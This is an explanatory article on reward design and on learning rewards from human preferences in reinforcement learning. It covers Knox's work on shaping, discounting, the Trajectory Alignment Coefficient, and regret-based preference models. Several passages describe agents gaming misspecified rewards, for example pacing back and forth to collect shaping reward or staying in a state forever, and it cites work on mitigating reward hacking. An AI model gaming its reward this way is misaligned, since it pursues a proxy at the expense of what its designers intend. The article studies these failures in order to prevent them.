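A well-aligned reward function can be hard to learn from. If an untrained driving agent receives a reward only on arrival, it may drive for a very long time without receiving any. Knox advises writing the aligned reward function first and putting any hints in a separate shaping function. The designer can then plot the true return and the shaped return during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is collecting shaping rewards at the expense of the task.

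One kind of shaping comes with a guarantee. In potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, to indicate how promising it is. If r is the true reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′, the agent instead receives

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves, so over a whole run everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The total reward of every run from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of those runs stays the same.

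If the potential in the gridworld from Knox's lecture is minus the distance to the goal, with no discounting, a step towards the goal earns an extra 1 and a step away loses 1, so pacing back and forth gains nothing. For an agent that starts five cells away, this raises the total reward for a direct run from −5 to 0 and for a 15-step run from −15 to −10, so the direct run is still better by 10.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that, in tasks that continue forever, the guarantee holds for all comparisons only if the behaviours have the same distribution of starting states. If a time limit cuts a run short, the potential of the last state stays in the total and can change the ranking of behaviours. Knox adds that people often overlook the guarantee's original assumptions, including that the agent stores a separate value for every state instead of estimating values with a neural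 network. If the true reward is misaligned, safe shaping preserves the misalignment. Eight of the closely studied driving papers used shaping, but none of them used this or any other recognized safe method.

### Two discount factors

Knox also wants designers to keep two discount factors, one for the problem and one for the algorithm. The first is part of what the designer is asking for, because it determines how much later outcomes count. The algorithm's discount factor is a setting that makes learning more stable by giving less weight to the distant future.

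Confusing them can change the task. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a loop that gives a reward of 1 and then 0 and a loop that gives 0 and then 2. The second loop gives twice as much reward over time, but with a discount factor below 0.5 the best policy is to choose the first.

Even a discount factor close to 1 can make an agent short-sighted. Driving software often works in steps of 0.1 seconds. With a factor of 0.99, a reward loses 90% of its value after log(0.1)/log(0.99) ≈ 229 steps, or 22.9 seconds. The penalty for a crash one minute away is discounted to about 0.24% of its full value. With a factor of 0.999, a reward takes nearly four minutes to lose 90% of its value.

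Knox recommends defining the problem without discounting whenever the task has a natural end. He argues that people don't discount outcomes exponentially when they judge them, and that an undiscounted return is easier to interpret. The algorithm can still discount, and in the deep-learning papers he had seen, it usually used a discount factor of 0.99 or less. The agent then learns from a somewhat different objective than the one the designer specified. Keeping the problem's discount factor separate from the algorithm's lets the designer see this difference and measure agents by the true return, but it doesn't remove the difference.

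### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

To tune weights by comparing rankings, a designer needs to know how close the rankings are. Knox and James MacGlashan described ways to find misalignment in a 2024 workshop paper, *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives*, but their methods say only whether it exists. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Calarina Muslimani, Knox and others introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measures how much there is. It applies a version of Kendall's tau to a person's ranking and the reward function's:

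score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

In the earlier example, a car can arrive, stay parked or crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50, or take a gamble that ends in a crash 10% of the time and in arrival otherwise. A cautious person ranks these as arrive, stay parked, gamble, crash, but the reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The designer can raise the score by lowering the return for a crash.

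| Return for a crash | Expected return of the gamble | Same order | Opposite order | Tied under the reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A score of 1 means only that the reward function ranks these four items in the same order as the person. With a crash at −100, it would still favor sending the car out at a 5% risk of crashing, because the expected return is 4.5. The score also counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. At 0.67, the reward function has only one pair wrong, but that pair determines whether a dangerous car goes on the road.

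The choice of items therefore matters, and the paper recommends trajectories that show clearly different behaviour. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories ranked 54 reward functions much as scores from 1,200 did, with an average correlation of 0.83.

### Whether the score helps designers

The first user study had 11 practitioners choose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. They could always consult a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from a domain expert but actually based on the task's true measure. Each participant worked under three conditions. They picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the scores, and 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings as well, compared with 50% for guessing. They also reported a lower mental workload with the scores.

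The test was favourable to the score because the ranking contained no human error and, in 11 of the 12 pairs, one reward function trained agents that hardly ate at all. People also seemed to choose faster with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measurement excluded the time needed to produce the ranking.

Muslimani and a team at Sony AI, this time without Knox, set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (January 2026). Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. After each change, all participants saw the new returns for both clips in each pair, and six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on the final reward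 functions reached the pad in 63% of test landings for the group that saw the score and 20% for the group that didn't.

The individual results are more mixed.

| Final alignment score | Saw the score while tuning? | Landings on the pad | Rounds of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% | 89 |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% | 80 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% | 19 |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% | 55 |
| 0.68 | No | 0% | 8 |
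| 0.64 | No | 99% | 86 |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% | 5 |
| 0.61 | No | 0% | 21 |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% | 16 |
| 0.41 | No | 0% | 54 |
| 0.24 | No | 0% | 79 |

All three reward functions that scored below 0.5 failed completely, so a low score looks like a useful warning. A high score is a poor guarantee of success, because among the reward functions that scored 0.61, 0.62 and 0.64, one never got the lander onto the pad and the other two almost always did. The averages also depend heavily on individuals, since one more success in the group of five would have doubled its success rate to about 40%.

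Failure in training doesn't prove that a reward function is misaligned, either. The participant who scored 0.73 gave a reward of 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. Agents may have failed because they landed safely too rarely to learn much, or because the reward was apparently the same for landing beside the pad as on it.

The score saved participants little work. Those who saw it went through an average of 44 rounds of tuning, against 50 for the others. The researchers therefore developed Soft-TAC, which replaces the count of agreements with a smooth approximation so that a computer can adjust the weights. It learned reward functions from the 148 comparisons, and agents trained with them reached the pad 70% of the time, against 50% for the usual way of learning from preferences. Each method had ten training runs, so that difference could easily be chance. Agents trained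 with Lunar Lander's own reward function, which its designers wrote by hand, reached the pad 100% of the time.

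## Learning a reward function from human feedback

A designer who cannot write a good reward function can try to learn one from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain their choices. The designer no longer has to write the function by hand, but has to assume how people's wishes lead to their choices. Knox thinks researchers have been as careless with this assumption as with reward functions.

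In *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox calls a key part of the usual assumption "unstudied and unvalidated" and illustrates the danger with a system that offers to do errands and reads a nod as yes. In Bulgaria, where a nod means no, it would take your car for an oil change you had declined and would not take your child swimming when you had agreed.

The news feed Knox described to Wolman has the same fault. More data would not help, because the feed would count every click the user later regretted as further evidence that the user valued the material.

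Knox's early method TAMER had a person watch an agent and signal approval or disapproval as it acted. The agent learned to predict these signals and chose the action it expected the person to rate highest. It did not add up future signals, because Knox reasoned that people already consider an action's consequences when they judge it.

### Partial return and regret

In a typical RLHF study, a person watches two short stretches of a trajectory, called segments, and picks the better one. The algorithm then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. This requires a preference model, a formula for how likely a person with a given reward function is to pick one segment over another. Knox (2025), in *Building RLHF around psychological models of human preference*, describes this formula as effectively a psychological model, which the algorithm inverts to infer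 people's hidden desires from their choices.

The usual formula compares partial returns. The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards within it. For segments σ₁ and σ₂,

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic(Σr in σ₁ − Σr in σ₂), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Equal sums give each segment a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives the better one about 88%.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed comparing regret instead. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage of the action is

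A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

It is 0 for a best action and negative for any other, so it shows how much a mistake costs. The regret of a segment is the total cost of its mistakes, −ΣA*(s, a), and the formula becomes

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic(regret of σ₂ − regret of σ₁).

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a gridworld that gives a reward of −1 per step. Two segments last two steps each, so both have a partial return of −2, and the usual formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. In one segment the agent walks towards the goal and has a regret of 0. In the other it walks away. Each step away wastes two steps, the step itself and the one needed to undo it, so the regret is 4. The regret formula gives the first segment a 98% chance of being preferred.

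In another of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall and another escapes the wall with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the second car's reward and the first car hasn't crashed yet.

### Which model fits people better

Knox and colleagues first consider what could be learned from perfect data, meaning infinitely many choices that cover every pair of segments and follow one of the formulas exactly. If the choices follow the regret formula, any reward function that fits them has the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof uses the fact that a segment has zero regret only if all its actions are optimal. The top-ranked segments therefore show which actions are optimal in each state, and any reward function that reproduces the ranking must make the same actions optimal.

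Partial return offers no such guarantee. If a designer adds 2 to every reward in the gridworld, each step earns +1 instead of −1. Segments of equal length gain the same amount, so the formula predicts the same choices as before, and no number of these choices can show which reward function is the true one. But with the new rewards, the agent does best by avoiding the goal forever.

The guarantee is useful only if people judge by something like regret. To test this, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to steer a delivery van around a 10×10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each step cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface. Coins earned $1 and roadblocks cost $1. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers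 had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

They measured each formula's cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the formula gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. Always guessing 50% scores 0.69, partial return scores 0.62 and regret scores 0.57. These scores are roughly equivalent to giving people's actual choices probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret does better, but neither formula predicts people's choices well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because any pair that a person rated as equal has a loss of at least 0.69.

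Regret also needed less data. With roughly 18 to 90 choices, it led to a reward function that produced near-optimal driving more often than partial return did, and with about 180 or more, both formulas always did. The setup favored partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of choices solely to help it. Without that batch, partial return led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

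Because the van always moved as directed, the experiment cannot distinguish regret from a model based on change in expected return, in which people add up the rewards in a segment and consider how much better or worse the agent's prospects have become. The two models make different predictions only when chance is involved. For example, buying a lottery ticket that wins is a bad decision with a good outcome, so only the model based on change in expected return would rate it highly.

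### Mistaking regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods that assume people judge by partial return work so well even if people don't. The partial-return and regret formulas both add up a score for each step and compare the totals. The score is the reward under partial return and the optimal advantage, A*, under regret. If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, the algorithm will learn an approximation of A* and treat it as a reward function.

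If the approximation of A* were perfect, this mistake would not harm the agent's behaviour. The best actions would earn 0 and all others would earn less, so the agent would get the highest return only by always choosing a best action. It might even learn faster, because each reward would immediately show whether the action was good. Potential-based shaping produces A* as the reward when each state's potential is V*.

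A* also has the weakness Knox sees in reward shaping. In the gridworld, it gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. Like the similar rule in his lecture, it scores the route the agent takes, so it would mislead the agent if someone moved the goal.

Errors in the approximation can do more damage. Choices between segments of equal length don't determine the overall level of the scores, so the algorithm could just as well learn 1.5 and −0.5 as 0 and −2. With 1.5 and −0.5, pacing back and forth would earn 1 per round trip, and the agent would never arrive. If the scores are too low, an agent may end its run early when it should keep going.

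Knox and colleagues compared this misuse of A* with picking the action with the highest learned score in each state. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which approach did better from whether the agent could gain reward by going round in a loop. Adding imaginary steps with zero reward after the end of each run moved the scores closer to the right level but didn't fully correct them. The researchers recommend picking the highest-scoring action, which is simpler and doesn't depend on the scores' overall level. They generated all the choices from the regret formula, so these runs show what happens if people judge by regret but don't test whether people do so.

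The consequences can be much worse if the learned function scores states instead of actions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. The person may enjoy vegetables or may only want to be healthy, and an algorithm can easily treat the means as the end. They also describe an agent that must pass through an unpleasant state to reach a large reward that it can collect only rarely. If the learned function gives even a little credit for being in the unpleasant state, the agent may stay there forever, which is the worst it can do under the true reward. A* would not have this effect, because it gives a negative score to staying when moving on is better.

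### Language models and Contrastive Preference Learning

In *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) applies the analysis to chatbots. He treats a conversation as a sequence of decisions in which each complete response is one action. Labellers compare single responses, an algorithm learns a score from their choices, and developers train the model to give the highest-scoring response at each turn.

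If the score is a reward, this training ignores how a response affects the rest of the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. If the score is an optimal advantage, the training doesn't need that assumption, because A* already accounts for later consequences. For example, a clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately, but a labeller who thinks ahead may still prefer it to a hasty answer. Knox hypothesises that labellers judge by regret and that engineers have been applying the regret model without knowing it.

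The algorithm is the same under both interpretations, so its success cannot show which is right, and the talk includes no test of how labellers judge responses. The difference would matter if people compared sequences of several responses. With a discount factor of 0, partial return counts only the first response in a sequence, while regret counts every response.

Joey Hejna, Knox and others used regret to avoid learning a reward function at all. Their 2023 method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), relies on a form of reinforcement learning that encourages the agent to keep some randomness in its choices. In that setting, A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s), where π*(a|s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in state s, and α sets how much randomness is encouraged. Substituting this into the regret formula gives

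P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic(α Σ log π(a|s) in σ₁ − α Σ log π(a|s) in σ₂).

The algorithm can therefore adjust the policy directly, making the actions in preferred segments more probable than those in rejected ones. This avoids the most computationally demanding part of using regret, which is recomputing the best possible behaviour each time the estimated reward function changes. Knox says in the talk that the method scaled to robotic manipulation tasks.

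*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) objects that CPL treats the segments people see as if an optimal agent had produced them. Its version of regret accounts for how the agent that produced a segment would actually continue. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on that version to tune language models and argues that regret suits the way people imagine alternatives.

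### Guiding people towards a model

Researchers can also try to make people's choices fit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in gridworlds, comparing each with a control group (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025).

| Method | Target model | People (guided / control) | Choices closer to target? | Better learned reward? |
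|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each segment's partial return or regret | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show each segment's partial return or regret | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Teach people to calculate it | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one task, test in another | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
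| Teach it in one task, test in another | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Change the question, in a task with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Change the question, in a task with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | Unclear | Mixed |

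Showing people the numbers works, but it requires knowing the true reward function, which would then not need to be learned. Teaching is more practical. According to the paper's conclusion, all the teaching led to better reward functions, but the detailed results include one clear exception, for partial return. Teaching regret in one task did not carry over to another, perhaps because the calculation tired people out. They also had less room to improve, since the untrained group's choices in the second task fitted regret better than the choices of people trained in partial return fitted partial return.

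Changing the question is the easiest method. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage judging by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage judging by regret. The effects were small. In the task with chance, a question meant to get people to judge by change in expected return significantly shifted them towards regret instead.

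Most of the groups had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests also treat each choice as a separate data point, although each person made dozens, so the tests probably overstate the certainty. The researchers used performance curves rather than a statistical test to judge whether the learned rewards were better.

### Objections

Regret depends on the optimal policy, which the labeller may not know. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The labeller wrongly believes that leaving by the left edge brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers a move to the left. An algorithm that knows the real layout, and assumes the labeller does too, will conclude that something on the left is valuable.

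Their alternative, bootstrapped return, adds the labeller's estimate of what will follow to the rewards in the segment. The algorithm learns this estimate together with the reward function, so the labeller's false belief distorts the estimate rather than the reward function. They prove that this recovers an aligned reward function under certain assumptions about how people's choices between segments relate to their preferences over complete futures. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also object that people may not know the optimal policy. Their model requires only that people can roughly predict how the agent they are watching will continue.

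Even a labeller who knows the optimal policy can mislead an agent that cannot follow it. For example, a path along a cliff edge may be the best route for a robot that never slips but a terrible one for a clumsy robot. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) argues that, for this reason, regret-based choices can lead to catastrophically bad policies. It proposes a model in which people judge actions by what they believe the agent will be able to do after training.

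Knox and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that regret assumes people can recognise good decisions. They had designed the delivery task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route, and regret still predicted choices better than partial return. This result only partly answers the objection, because people are unlikely to have many false beliefs about a small grid whose rules they have just learned. As Marklund and Van Roy point out, people want AI systems partly for decisions they can't make well themselves.

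The algorithm doesn't have access to the optimal policy either. In the delivery task, Knox and colleagues estimated it from a set of ready-made policies, which was slower than using partial return. They are optimistic that this can scale, because inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, started with the same difficulty and has made great progress.

People may also follow neither model. Knox and colleagues expect people to deviate from any simple formula, and their results show such deviations. Evidence from outside the group supports the criticism of partial return more clearly than it supports regret. In a small robotics study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments with the total reward shown above each. In some comparisons, most of them chose the segment with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This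 is evidence against partial return, but the study did not test regret.

Guiding people might also distort what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how people express their wishes. In their experiments they could keep those wishes fixed by telling everyone what each event was worth. Real labellers have their own wishes, and someone trained to judge immediate outcomes might leave out later consequences that matter to them without the researchers noticing. Leaving people unguided doesn't solve this, since any question influences the answers. The researchers suggest collecting judgements of both partial return and regret. An algorithm could then learn from partial return that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from regret that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

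### Learned and designed rewards

In his lecture slides, Knox says that the "reward function" from RLHF is not a reward function in the usual sense. If people judge by regret, the function learned from their choices scores actions rather than outcomes.

This makes feedback easier to use, because people have already considered the long-term effects and the agent doesn't have to work them out. But it also limits the agent to people's judgement. A chess player who thinks it is always a mistake to give up the queen will reject a sacrifice that would win the game, and an agent trained on that player's choices will learn to avoid it. An agent that receives 1 for winning and 0 otherwise could discover that the sacrifice works. A well-specified reward could therefore lead an agent to good choices that people can't recognise as good, although Knox warns that rewards that arrive much later are harder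 to learn from. A method that separated people's goals from their beliefs, as Marklund and Van Roy propose, might remove some of this limit by learning that the player wants to win without also learning the mistaken belief about the queen.

Learned reward functions need checking too, and nearly all of the eight sanity checks apply to them, including the one that compares a crash with a parked car.

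Designers can also combine the two methods. They can choose the outcomes that matter by hand and use people's comparisons to set the weights, as Soft-TAC does by turning the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient into a training objective. Comparing complete runs also makes the choice of preference model matter less. If two runs start in the same state, involve no chance and continue to the end, their regrets differ by the same amount as their returns, so both formulas predict the same choice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete runs partly to avoid the mismatch between partial return and human judgement. However, a single judgement on a long run makes it harder for the algorithm to identify which steps led to that judgement.
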